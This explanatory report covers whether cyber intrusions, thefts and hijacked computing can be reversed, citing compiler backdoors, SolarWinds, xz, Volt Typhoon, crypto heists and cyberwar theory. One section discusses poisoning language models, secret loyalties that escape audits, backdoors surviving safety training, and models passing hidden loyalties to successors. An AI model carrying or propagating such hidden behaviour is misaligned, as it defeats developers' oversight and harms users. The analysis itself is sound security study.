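A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people write and read, into machine code, which computers run. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explains how a compiler can carry an implant that appears nowhere in any source code. The trick has three steps:

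1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes to the new version.
3. Compile this altered compiler once, then delete both changes from its source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. But the compiler in use still contains both changes and passes them on to every later version of itself. A suspicious owner could read every line of source code for both programs, find nothing wrong and recompile them, and the new login program would still accept the secret password. Tools for inspecting machine code may not help either if the same compiler built them.

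Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects someone who uses untrusted code (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). He added that he could have put the hidden code in another tool that handles programs, or even in a processor's microcode, and that such code is harder to detect at lower levels.

According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of programming notes, Thompson has confirmed that he carried out his compiler attack inside his own organisation. A colleague in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. While investigating, that department rebuilt the compiler from lower-level code, which accidentally broke the chain of infected compilers. The extra byte came from a mistake in Thompson's code, so a more careful attacker might not have left that clue.

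The best reply came 25 years later, when Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to check a compiler using a second one written by somebody else. The owner of a suspect compiler (A) compiles its source code (S) with the independent compiler (T), which produces a new compiler (B). B's machine code will differ from A's even if neither has been tampered with, because T translates differently, but B should behave exactly as S specifies. The owner then compiles S again, this time with B, and compares the result with A byte by byte.

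If A contains no hidden code, A and B follow the same instructions and must produce identical output from the same source. Compiling S with A produces A, so compiling S with B should produce an exact copy of A. Any hidden addition to A that is missing from S shows up as a difference. Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted.

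A match only shows that compiler A corresponds to its source code S, so someone still has to read S for flaws. The check also fails if compiler T contains the same hidden addition as A. If each compiler had a 1% chance of carrying it, and the chances were independent, both would carry it in 1 case out of 10,000. The risk is higher if the compilers share an ancestor, since a corrupted ancestor could have infected both. So Thompson was right that a system can't fully certify itself, but an owner with several independent tools can make deception very difficult.

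### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing networks. In 2020 the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service hid a backdoor in it, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). The intruders had planted malware on the server that builds Orion. The malware replaced a source file with an altered version during compilation, then restored the original. SolarWinds' programmers therefore saw nothing wrong in their code, and the company signed the altered updates as genuine.

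SolarWinds notified about 33,000 customers and said that fewer than 18,000 may have used the altered version, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. It estimated that the intruders went on to break into fewer than 100 of those, or roughly one in 180. A National Security Council official counted nine federal agencies among the victims, as Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* reported. Every customer that received the backdoor had to find out whether the intruders had used it.

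In December 2020 CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion. That took hours, but evicting the intruders took much longer. In some networks they had stolen the keys used to verify users' logins, so they could pose as any employee without using Orion. In March 2021 CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, estimated that full recovery would take 12 to 18 months. In May CISA told the affected agencies that eviction would require cutting their networks off from the internet for three to five days. There appears to be no public record of when the last victim finished.

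GAO also found that agencies had preserved data unevenly, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. An agency that has deleted its old logs can't establish everywhere the intruders went, even if it removes everything it finds.

SolarWinds later began building its software in separate environments and comparing the results. An intruder would now have to alter each environment in the same way to go unnoticed. Wheeler's method relies on the same principle.

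### Barracuda and xz

Barracuda sold an appliance that filtered customers' email. A Chinese group that security researchers call UNC4841 (see Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841*) began breaking into these appliances in October 2022. Barracuda discovered the flaw the group was using in May 2023 and sent out a patch within days. In June it told customers to replace every affected appliance immediately, even if they had installed the patch. At the time it had found signs of compromise on about 5% of active appliances.

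The patch closed the hole the intruders had used but did not remove the malware they had already installed. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found that the intruders responded to the patch by installing more malware. On a small share of appliances, they had also prepared for the device to be replaced by placing a backdoor in its saved configuration. A customer who copied the old settings to a new appliance could have infected it. Replacing a device therefore removes the implant only if the owner checks anything copied from the old one.

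The xz backdoor of 2024 shows how much it helps to discover an implant earlier. Many versions of the Linux operating system include xz, a free program for compressing files. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for over two years, won the trust of its maintainer and then released two versions with a backdoor. Part of the backdoor's code was only in the packages prepared for release, so people reading the public source repository would have missed it.

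Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first altered version came out. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two common forms of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Removing it only required going back to an older version of xz.

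Even after the altered version was removed, nobody knew whether intruders had already used it. The makers of openSUSE, another form of Linux, therefore advised anyone who had run the altered version on a machine reachable from the internet to reinstall the whole system. Canonical delayed a test release of Ubuntu by a week and rebuilt all the packages it had made since the altered version arrived.

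### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into American electricity, water, transport and communications networks. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI judged that it was preparing to carry out destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. They said it had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

The FBI had removed Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of home routers that the group had used to disguise its traffic. According to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024), the group soon set up new servers, although researchers saw no traffic across them until September.

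The latest official statement on whether Volt Typhoon has lost its access appears to be from July 2025. Kristina Walter, a director at the NSA, told a conference that the intruders had wanted to stay quietly in American networks for a very long time and that "they really failed", according to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. She credited government and private defenders with finding the intruders and teaching others how to look for them. But she gave few details, and the NSA was assessing its own work.

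Later evidence is less encouraging. The security company Dragos said in February 2026 that a group closely matching Volt Typhoon kept embedding malware in American utilities during 2025. Its chief executive, Robert Lee, said the intruders had reached the systems that manage industrial processes and had taken nothing useful as intellectual property, according to a news report reposted by SoylentNews (2026).

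In October 2026 researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecoms company Lumen, described a relay network that Volt Typhoon had used for about three years. The hackers built a new chain of up to six hijacked devices and virtual networks each time they visited a victim (McLaughlin, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, 2026). They could assemble a chain in under two minutes, and a session lasted about four hours on average (The Vanguard USA, *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network*, 2026). *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) put the number of infiltrated infrastructure networks in the hundreds. Unnamed sources told DiMolfetta that the victims included utilities and Energy Department facilities (*China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, 2026).

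Volt Typhoon left little to remove. Investigators found stolen passwords, erased logs and malware that existed only in a computer's memory, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). Restarting the computer clears the malware from memory but doesn't change the stolen passwords.

Dragos and Lumen sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in the threat. Their findings also don't directly contradict Walter, because defenders may have expelled the group from the networks they knew about while it broke into others. But no official appears to have said that all its access is gone. In October 2026, CISA's Chris Butera said that actors affiliated with Beijing were still embedding themselves in critical infrastructure, though he was speaking about Chinese groups in general (ExecutiveGov,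 *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*, 2026). BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) points out that the 2026 US threat assessment omits Volt Typhoon, but the omission is not evidence that the group was evicted.

### Why access does not last

An intruder can keep a stolen document forever but has to maintain access. That access can be lost if a patch closes the way in, a utility replaces an old router for reasons unrelated to security, or a new employee notices an odd login. Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, before the utility learned of it in November 2023.

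Suppose that each foothold has a 5% chance of ending in any given month. The share that survives n months is

0.95^n

which is 54% after one year, 29% after two and 16% after three. A group with 100 footholds would have about 16 left after three years unless it kept breaking into new networks, and it would have to add five a month to stay at 100. A state preparing for a war that may never come has to pay for this work every year.

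Finding one implant probably makes others more likely to be found, which worsens the attacker's position. When investigators publish a technique, hundreds of victims can search for it in the same week. According to The Record, Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that publicity about Volt Typhoon had forced the group to abandon earlier methods.

Using an implant for sabotage usually reveals it, because the owner investigates failures such as power outages. The attacker may therefore get only one use from access that took years to build, and has to decide whether the occasion is worth losing it. An intruder who only spies can read email for years without disturbing anything.

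By the retention test, access is an irreversible gain only if the victim never finds it or can't remove it. The intruder's knowledge of the system is harder to take away. A plan of a power station's control system stays useful after the victim removes the intruder, as long as the station keeps that design, and it would make a second break-in more dangerous.

### The cost of doubt

Victims who can't be sure that a device is clean may have to discard it anyway. Let p be the chance that it still contains an implant, L the harm the implant would cause and C the cost of replacing the device. Replacement is worthwhile if

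p × L > C

Suppose a company has 20 identical appliances and knows that an intruder has altered one of them, but not which. Each costs $5,000 to replace, and the implant would cause $500,000 of harm if left in place. Each appliance has a 5% chance of being the altered one, so the expected harm from keeping it is $25,000, which is more than the cost of replacing it. The company should therefore replace all 20, even though 19 are sound.

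A good test can save most of that money. If a test finds 90% of such implants and raises no false alarms, an appliance that passes has only about a 0.5% chance of containing one. The expected harm falls to about $2,600, so the company can keep the appliance. If the test finds only half of them, the chance after a pass is still 2.6%, and replacing the appliance is still the better choice. Running the same test twice adds little, because a test that misses an implant once will probably miss it again.

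Governments have accepted such costs without publicly proving that an implant exists. The US Congress has made nearly $5 billion available for smaller telecoms companies to remove equipment built by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In August 2026 the White House declared an emergency over foreign-made equipment for the power grid, and its order allows the government to isolate or replace components that pose too great a risk, according to The Blaze's *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026). Replacing sound transformers could be very expensive, given the waits for large ones.

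The victim's expense benefits only some attackers. A thief gains nothing when a company buys new routers, but a rival gains from any time or money the company diverts from competing with it. A rival could even plant one implant where the victim is likely to find it, hoping the victim will then distrust everything else.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes an extreme case in a fictional scenario set in late 2028. Chinese intelligence officers corrupt an AI system that writes most new American software, so that it adds subtle flaws. When its developer finds out nine months later, nobody can separate safe code from unsafe code, so companies and government agencies rewrite years of work. As with the 20 appliances, people who can't tell which parts are bad have to replace the good ones too.

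### Hidden behaviour in AI models

Many organisations install or rent the same few AI models, so anyone who corrupts one of those models can reach every organisation that uses it, as with an altered software update. The attacker may not need to break into the developer's network, because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, and an attacker can publish text for them to collect.

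Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 experiment by researchers at Anthropic and other institutions, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, this was about 0.00016% of the training data. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant, although the larger models trained on far more text. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. Leading models are much larger, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach one of them something complicated.

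A secret loyalty would be more dangerous than a backdoor that responds to a fixed phrase, because the model would work for somebody's interests in many different situations while appearing normal. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the awareness and independence for the most sophisticated form of this, but may soon acquire them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that tests from outside seldom exposed a limited loyalty planted in small models, but checks of the training data did expose it. A developer that keeps its training data can therefore search for tampering better than a customer who has only the finished model.

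A corrupted model's malicious behaviour is part of its weights, so it can't be removed by deleting a file. More training may weaken it, but in earlier experiments backdoors could survive safety training, and training against them sometimes taught the model to conceal them. Removing the poisoned data and retraining from a point before the model learned from it is more reliable, but could mean paying for most of the training run again.

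Replacing the model with a newer one may not remove the implant if the old model helped to make the new one. Developers use existing models to write code and training examples for new models and to judge their answers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how the head of an AI company could order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation would then do the same to its successor. Thompson's compiler likewise passed its hidden changes to later versions, although nobody could find them in the source code.

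Nobody has publicly shown a secret loyalty passing through several generations of leading models. But in a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model also came to prefer owls. The numbers had no visible connection with owls, so a person checking the data would have found nothing to remove. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models, which suggests that generating training data with another developer's model would offer some protection.

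Wheeler's comparison is hard to apply to AI models. An untampered compiler gives the same output every time, but two untampered training runs usually give different weights, so a difference between them doesn't prove tampering. A developer can still use an independently made model to look for tampering in its training data and code. This works only if the second model doesn't have the same hidden behaviour, which it might, because many developers train on the same public text and some train on one another's outputs.

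## Can stolen money and hijacked computing power be recovered?

Unlike a copied file, stolen money can go back to the victim and leave the thief with nothing. Recovery depends mostly on who keeps the record of ownership and whether they are able and willing to change it.

### Why banks can undo a payment

A bank balance is an entry in the bank's records. To send money abroad, a bank lowers the sender's balance and instructs another bank, often through intermediaries, to raise the recipient's. Each of these banks can delay a payment that looks suspicious, and each has to obey the courts of its country. While the money is still in an account, the banks can reverse the entries. A thief therefore has to turn it into something else, such as cash, before anyone asks for it back.

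In February 2016, intruders in the network of Bangladesh's central bank sent false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank keeps dollars. They tried to move about $1 billion, and $101 million went through, according to Bangladesh Post's *$81m seized from Philippine bank over Bangladesh Bank heist* (2025). OCCRP's *Bangladesh* (2023) lists a hacking group backed by the North Korean state as the main suspect.

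The thieves sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, but a misspelling of the recipient's name made an intermediary bank suspicious. The Sri Lankan bank later returned the money, according to *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (The Financial Express, 2025). The other $81 million went to four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines. Bangladesh asked RCBC to stop the payments, but the request arrived during a public holiday, and the branch paid out most of the money the next day. Much of it then passed through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover.

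Philippine authorities handed back $15.25 million later that year, according to Reuters' *Bangladesh retrieves a fifth of $81 million stolen in cyber heist*. RCBC itself had returned only $68,000, The New Nation reported. In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of the whole $81 million from RCBC. BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025) describes only a court order, though Bangladesh Post called it a recovery. Police admitted that they did not know when any money might arrive. If RCBC does pay, the payment will compensate Bangladesh without taking anything from the thieves.

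Thefts within one country are easier to reverse because one court can give orders to everyone involved. A public waste-disposal district in Vermont lost money to an online fraud in late January 2026. By early July, a federal judge had signed an order releasing $2.27 million for return to the district, according to *Over $2 Million in Stolen Funds Recovered by U.S. Attorney's Office*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont.

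### Why a cryptocurrency payment is final

Thousands of computers, rather than a single company, keep copies of the record of who owns bitcoin and follow the same rules for updating it. An owner spends coins by signing a payment with a secret number called a private key. The network accepts any payment with a valid signature and has no way to detect whether a thief made it. Once the payment is in the record, only the new holder's key can move the coins again.

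Victims can still recover stolen cryptocurrency if the police obtain the thief's private key. Colonial Pipeline, which had shut down its fuel pipeline during a ransomware attack in May 2021, paid the attackers 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The FBI traced the payment through the public record of bitcoin transactions to an address whose private key it had, and in June it seized 63.7 bitcoin. That was 85% of the coins but only about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had fallen. The FBI did not say how it got the key.

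Police can also seize coins after they identify a suspect. The Justice Department seized more than $2.8 million in cryptocurrency from a wallet controlled by Ianis Antropenko, whom prosecutors had charged with computer fraud and money laundering. Seizure is much harder when the thieves work for a government that protects them and keeps the wallet keys in its own country.

### Rewriting the record

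The people who run a network can also agree to change its record. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, the network whose currency is ether. When a member withdrew money, the program sent the ether before lowering the member's balance. In June 2016 somebody wrote a program that repeated the same withdrawal many times before the balance changed, and took 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

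The DAO's own rules prevented the thief from spending the ether for about a month. In July, before that period ended, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to an account from which the fund's members could reclaim it. A minority kept running the old software on principle. Ethereum therefore split into two networks with the same history up to July 2016, and everyone who had held ether before the split now held coins on both. On the older network, Ethereum Classic, the thief still had 3.6 million coins. *Privacy is Fungibility* (Lynham and Goodell, 2026) values them at about $2.17 million when the thief withdrew them that month.

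They express a thief's expected gain in a formula, which in simpler notation is

p × (m + e) − c

where p is the chance that the theft works, m is what the thief keeps on the network itself, e is what the thief gains elsewhere and c is the cost. After the DAO theft, m was zero, e was about $2.17 million and c was probably only a few transaction fees. The thief still made a profit, though about 96% less than the original haul.

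Cryptocurrency networks rarely rewrite their records to reverse a theft. Lynham and Goodell explain that taking coins from one holder can damage everyone's trust in how the network is run, and the value of all the coins depends on that trust. If a thief can spend the stolen coins at once, they get mixed with other people's, so undoing the theft would also undo honest payments.

### Bybit

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion, nearly all in ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Within a week, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to the North Korean government. Some people in the industry wanted Ethereum to reverse the theft, as it had reversed a different one in 2016, but its developers rejected the idea, partly because the thieves had already begun moving the ether through other services.

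By 20 March the thieves had converted 86% of the money stolen from Bybit to bitcoin, which is harder to trace, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. In April Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money, had lost track of 28% and had frozen less than 4%. Tracing the money is not enough to recover it, because investigators can watch a coin on the public record for years without being able to move it.

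According to the latest figures, from Bybit (2026), $48.4 million has been recovered and just over $30.5 million frozen, together about 5% of the theft. In August 2026 Bybit announced that it had sued North Korea in a US court and obtained an injunction against moving certain stolen coins. Exchanges that hold some of those coins will probably obey it, but North Korean hackers who control the keys to the coins they hold have no reason to.

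### Binance

Bybit's losses were the largest on record until 29 October 2026, when intruders took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group, which it calls TraderTraitor. This time almost half was in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. Cyprus Mail's *Binance $6.3bn hack explained* (2026) notes that the issuers of major stablecoins can freeze them remotely, but that nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether.

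The issuers froze about $2.67 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. A committee that oversees Arbitrum, a smaller network built on Ethereum, also froze 8,426 ether there, so even ether can be frozen when it is on a network with someone in charge. By late November, US authorities had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion in total, according to The Korea Times' *US takes action to recover over $1.1 bil. in cryptocurrency* (2026).

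A freeze stops the thief from spending the coins but does not return them to the victim. The US government has asked a court for ownership of $1.1 billion of the frozen money. If the court agrees, the issuer will create the same amount in new coins and give them to the government, according to Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack*. Binance received its first repayment, $27.8 million, in December, when the issuer moved frozen tokens out of the thieves' wallet without their consent (Jeong, *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*).

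Other people may also claim frozen money. In May 2026, people who had won $696 million in US court judgments against North Korea asked a New York court to keep $71 million from a different hack frozen so they could collect it, according to Law360's *Kim et al v. The Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025).

The rest of the Binance money is harder to stop. The FBI asked THORChain, a service for swapping currencies that has no central operator, to block the thieves. One of its founders made no commitment, replying that its transactions were public anyway. Earlier that day, a technical fault had led THORChain to halt most trading, including the thieves', according to The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026). Services like this can evidently stop payments in an emergency, so their reluctance to block thieves is at least partly a choice.

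| Theft | Taken | Recovered | Share recovered | Frozen or seized, not yet returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $101 million | $35.3 million | 35% | None known |
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million ether | 3.6 million ether | 100% | None |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 75 bitcoin | 63.7 bitcoin | 85% | None known |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | $48.4 million | 3% | $30.5 million |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | $27.8 million | 0.4% | About $2.9 billion |

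Binance has recovered the smallest share so far, but it may end up with far more than Bybit because so much of the money stolen from it could be frozen. Lynham and Goodell's formula assumes that a thief keeps either everything or nothing on the network, which does not fit a theft where issuers can freeze half. Binance also replaced its customers' money from its own funds, which moved the loss from the customers to the company but did not change the thieves' gain.

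### What North Korea does with the money

Stolen cryptocurrency is of little use to a government that can't spend it. The Binance thieves moved $242 million out of the original addresses on one network in two days, and lost about $22 million of it, or 9%, to fees and bad prices. The analysis company Elliptic expected them to sell their bitcoin through private brokers and Chinese money launderers. As of 6 November, Elliptic thought they had turned only a "negligible amount" into ordinary money, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026).

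Suppose the thieves eventually launder the full $3.4 billion that nobody has frozen. If the first conversions cost 9% and brokers take an assumed 20% of the rest, about $2.5 billion reaches the government. South Korea's central bank has estimated the North's yearly output at around $30 billion, so one theft would be worth about 8% of that. The real sum could be much lower, because exchanges recognise marked coins and thieves sometimes leave them untouched for years.

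The Justice Department says North Korea spends the proceeds of such thefts on weapons and other priorities. Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack* noted that North Korea denies responsibility for thefts of this kind. A UN panel of experts reported in 2024 that, according to one unnamed member state, cyberattacks brought in about half of North Korea's foreign currency. None of these sources traces a particular stolen coin to a particular missile, and that may be impossible because money is interchangeable. If stolen money pays for fuel imports, the government can spend its fuel budget on missiles.

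Once North Korea has spent stolen coins on machine tools or missile parts, seizing the wallet that holds them may force the supplier to give up the coins, but North Korea keeps the goods. The gain from stolen money can therefore be reversed only between the theft and the purchase, which can be a few hours for cash at a casino and several years for a billion dollars in bitcoin.

### Hijacked machines

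An intruder can run programs on someone else's computer only until the owner notices and switches it off or cancels the stolen password. But the owner cannot undo what the intruder has already done with the machine. Mined cryptocurrency is in the intruder's wallet, a model trained on the computer may already have been copied to another, and the intruder still has any passwords stolen from third parties.

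The intruder's gain can be far smaller than the owner's loss. Sysdig, a cloud security company, estimated in 2022 that one gang had mined about $8,100 of cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts and left the accounts' owners with bills of about $430,000, or $53 for every dollar the gang made. The gain can also be larger than the loss, such as when an intruder uses a company's own chips overnight and they would otherwise have stood idle. The company then loses little more than the electricity, while the intruder gets a night of computing.

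Intruders increasingly look for access to AI models as well as machines. Security researchers call the theft of model access LLMjacking. Some victims run a model on their own servers and leave it open to the internet. Others lose an API key, the password that a program uses to send requests to a commercial model, and have to pay for the thief's requests. The provider can cancel the key in seconds once somebody notices, but the thief keeps the model's answers, which could be attack code or material for training another model (distillation).

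In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack tool that finds exposed AI models and has them plan its break-ins. Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the tool's operators sent it their full instructions. The model was to scan for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. By using exposed models, the operators avoid paying for the model and avoid the bans that a provider would impose on their own accounts, and they are harder to identify.

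The honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for exposed settings files, so the figure shows how hard people are looking, not how many models they have hijacked. The honeypot also did not carry out the instructions, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted but not whether a real model would have done it.

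In February 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that Xanthorox was sold to criminals as a custom-built AI for hacking but ran on other companies' products, including Google's own Gemini. They warned that criminals need API keys to use such models at scale, which makes organisations with large AI accounts attractive targets. A seller who depends on other companies' models can lose the service whenever a provider closes the accounts it runs on.

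### What hijacked hardware is worth

Accelerators are the specialised chips that train and run AI models. If an intruder controls N of them for d days and uses a share u of their capacity, the gain in chip-hours is

N × 24 × d × u

An intruder with full use of 1,000 accelerators for 30 days would get 720,000 accelerator-hours. Rental prices vary with the chip and the contract, but $3 an hour is a reasonable assumption for an Nvidia H100, a common type. At that price, the stolen time is worth about $2.2 million. It would be worth $1.4 million at $2 an hour and $2.9 million at $4.

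OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that the company would have well over a million such chips running by the end of that year. The last column of the table shows how long one million chips would take to do the same computing, if all the chips were equally fast.

| Accelerators hijacked | Days | Chip-hours | Value at $3 an hour | Time for a company with one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
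| 8 | 3 | 576 | $1,700 | 2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 30 | 720,000 | $2.2 million | 43 minutes |
| 10,000 | 30 | 7.2 million | $21.6 million | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 90 | 21.6 million | $64.8 million | 22 hours |

Even 10,000 chips for three months would give the intruder less than a day of the large company's computing. There appears to be no public case of anyone hijacking that many chips, and an owner would probably notice long before three months had passed. Intruders can use less of each chip to stay hidden. In a campaign that the security company Oligo described in November 2025, the attackers limited their mining software to 60% of a machine's processing power. The same limit would reduce the total in the 1,000-chip example to 432,000 chip-hours, unless it also delayed discovery. An intruder would need 50 days at 60% to get as much computing as from 30 days at full use.

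The stolen 720,000 chip-hours are more significant compared with a single project. They equal roughly a quarter of the 2.8 million or so that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model. But training a large model needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and an intruder with a few chips in each of a hundred companies could not easily use them together. Running a finished model is easier to spread across separate locations. If one copy of a trillion-parameter model needs 16 chips, 1,000 chips could run about 60 copies, provided that each copy's chips were close together.

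Stealing money is a more promising way to get computing power than hijacking it. At $3 an hour each, about 38,000 accelerators can be rented for a year with $1 billion, and their owner has no reason to switch them off as long as the customer pays and looks legitimate. North Korea would have to rent them through intermediaries because of sanctions, and an AI system that paid for its own hardware would also need someone to accept its money.

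## When does a temporary lead become a lasting advantage?

Erik Gartzke, an American political scientist, argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that a cyberattack rarely gives one state a lasting advantage over another. Shutting down a power grid or closing an airport could be very costly, but he expected victims to repair most such damage quickly and at modest expense. Once the systems work again, the victim is about as strong as before. An attacker who wants to cause more than a nuisance therefore has to exploit the outage while it lasts, which between hostile states usually means using force.

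Gartzke compared cyberattacks to First World War artillery barrages, which could clear an enemy trench but still needed infantry to break through. States with capable armed forces are best placed to follow a cyberattack with force, so he predicted that cyberwar would mostly help the strong against the weak. In the Belfer Center's *Making Sense of Cyberwar* (2014), a short version of the article, he noted that Stuxnet and the attacks on Estonia and Georgia fitted this pattern.

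American officials had warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", and Gartzke examined the comparison. Japan attacked the American fleet in 1941 to gain time to seize the oilfields of South-East Asia and fortify its conquests before the United States could respond. Gartzke imagined Japan using bombs that disabled ships for hours, days or weeks instead of sinking them. Japan would then have started the same war without gaining the time it needed, and he thought its leaders would almost certainly have preferred not to fight.

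Martin Libicki had come to a similar view in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a 2009 RAND study for the US Air Force. "Permanent effects are hard to produce," he wrote. Unlike a bomb, which supplies its own force, a cyberattack works only by exploiting a flaw in the victim's system, and the victim can then fix that flaw.

This reasoning fits outages better than it fits races or thefts, since a theft leaves nothing to repair. Gartzke also treated the victim's losses during an outage as sunk, so they should have little effect on what the victim does next. That seems about right for a country that spends a day without electricity, but it is wrong for a laboratory that loses three months of a two-year race, because its rival has kept working. Gartzke allowed for an exception if someone found a way for cyberattacks to alter the balance of power permanently.

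Smeets (2018), in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, objected that Gartzke had set too hard a test by asking whether cyberwar could be the "final arbiter" of disputes between states. Armies, navies and air forces seldom decide a war on their own either. This is a good reason not to dismiss cyberattacks as useless, but it doesn't refute Gartzke's main claim that an attacker has to combine them with something else.

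### Cyberattacks in the Ukraine war

Russia's war against Ukraine is the best evidence so far of what happens when an attacker has both skilled hackers and an army. In *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024), Jason Healey sorted wartime cyber operations by timing (before hostilities, behind the lines or in battle) and by five kinds of purpose, from stealing information to disabling weapons. He found examples for almost all of the 15 combinations, mostly from Ukraine.

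Russian intelligence spied on Ukraine's railways, which carry heavy weapons towards the front. A hacker aligned with Russia claimed to have broken into Delta, a Ukrainian system that shows commanders where friendly and enemy troops are. Both sides have hacked drones on the battlefield. Healey thought many such operations had been useful to the forces involved, but he also quoted a judgement that they "have not achieved any systemic effects" and had arguably been less cost-effective than conventional fire.

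This supports Gartzke's view that cyberattacks don't settle wars by themselves. It also suggests that having an army ready is not enough, because the follow-up has to succeed before the victim recovers. Russia disabled the Viasat modems as its troops crossed the border, but still failed to take Kyiv.

One war can't show what cyberattacks will achieve in others, and armed forces may still be learning how to use them. Healey pointed out that aircraft seemed fragile and of limited use before the First World War, yet air forces had discovered nearly all their missions within 15 years of the first powered flight.

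### Campaigns of many small thefts

In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* (2020), Richard Harknett and Max Smeets argue that a state can gain on a rival through a campaign, a series of coordinated operations whose effects add up. No single operation has to be decisive or serious enough to start a war. They agree that cyberattacks are poor tools for forcing another state to give in, but they think the debate about cyberwar has overlooked this source of power.

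China is Harknett and Smeets's main example. A database compiled by security researchers listed 79 advanced hacking groups operating from China, not all of them clearly under government control. But Harknett and Smeets found few public cases of Chinese disruptive attacks on foreign targets, so counting only those attacks might make China look like the most peaceful of the major cyber powers.

Some of the stolen data may be more useful combined than separately. Hackers have taken the US personnel office's files, medical data from the insurer Anthem, travel records from United Airlines and hotel bookings from Marriott. An intelligence service that combined them could work out where an American official had been and perhaps which Chinese citizens had met him there.

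Harknett and Smeets also answer the Gillis' doubts about what China gained from stolen fighter designs. Data on the American F-35 apparently helped China make its own fighter harder to detect by radar from the front. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, had to rewrite software and redesign antennas, which took effort away from other work. China could also use the data to find ways to overwhelm the F-35 with large numbers of simpler weapons.

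Other scholars, including Joshua Rovner, regard cyber intrusion as an old intelligence contest in a new medium. Harknett and Smeets reply that networks let a state spy on so many targets at once, for so long, that individually minor gains can add up to a strategic one. This is a plausible account of how a campaign could produce a lasting shift in power, but they don't establish that one has. They don't measure how far the balance of power between China and the United States has moved, or subtract what American spies have learned about China.

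### How AI could change the argument

Nearly all of this evidence is about human hackers. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considered how AI might change each of 66 arguments and propositions about cyber conflict. He called his assessments preliminary and uncertain.

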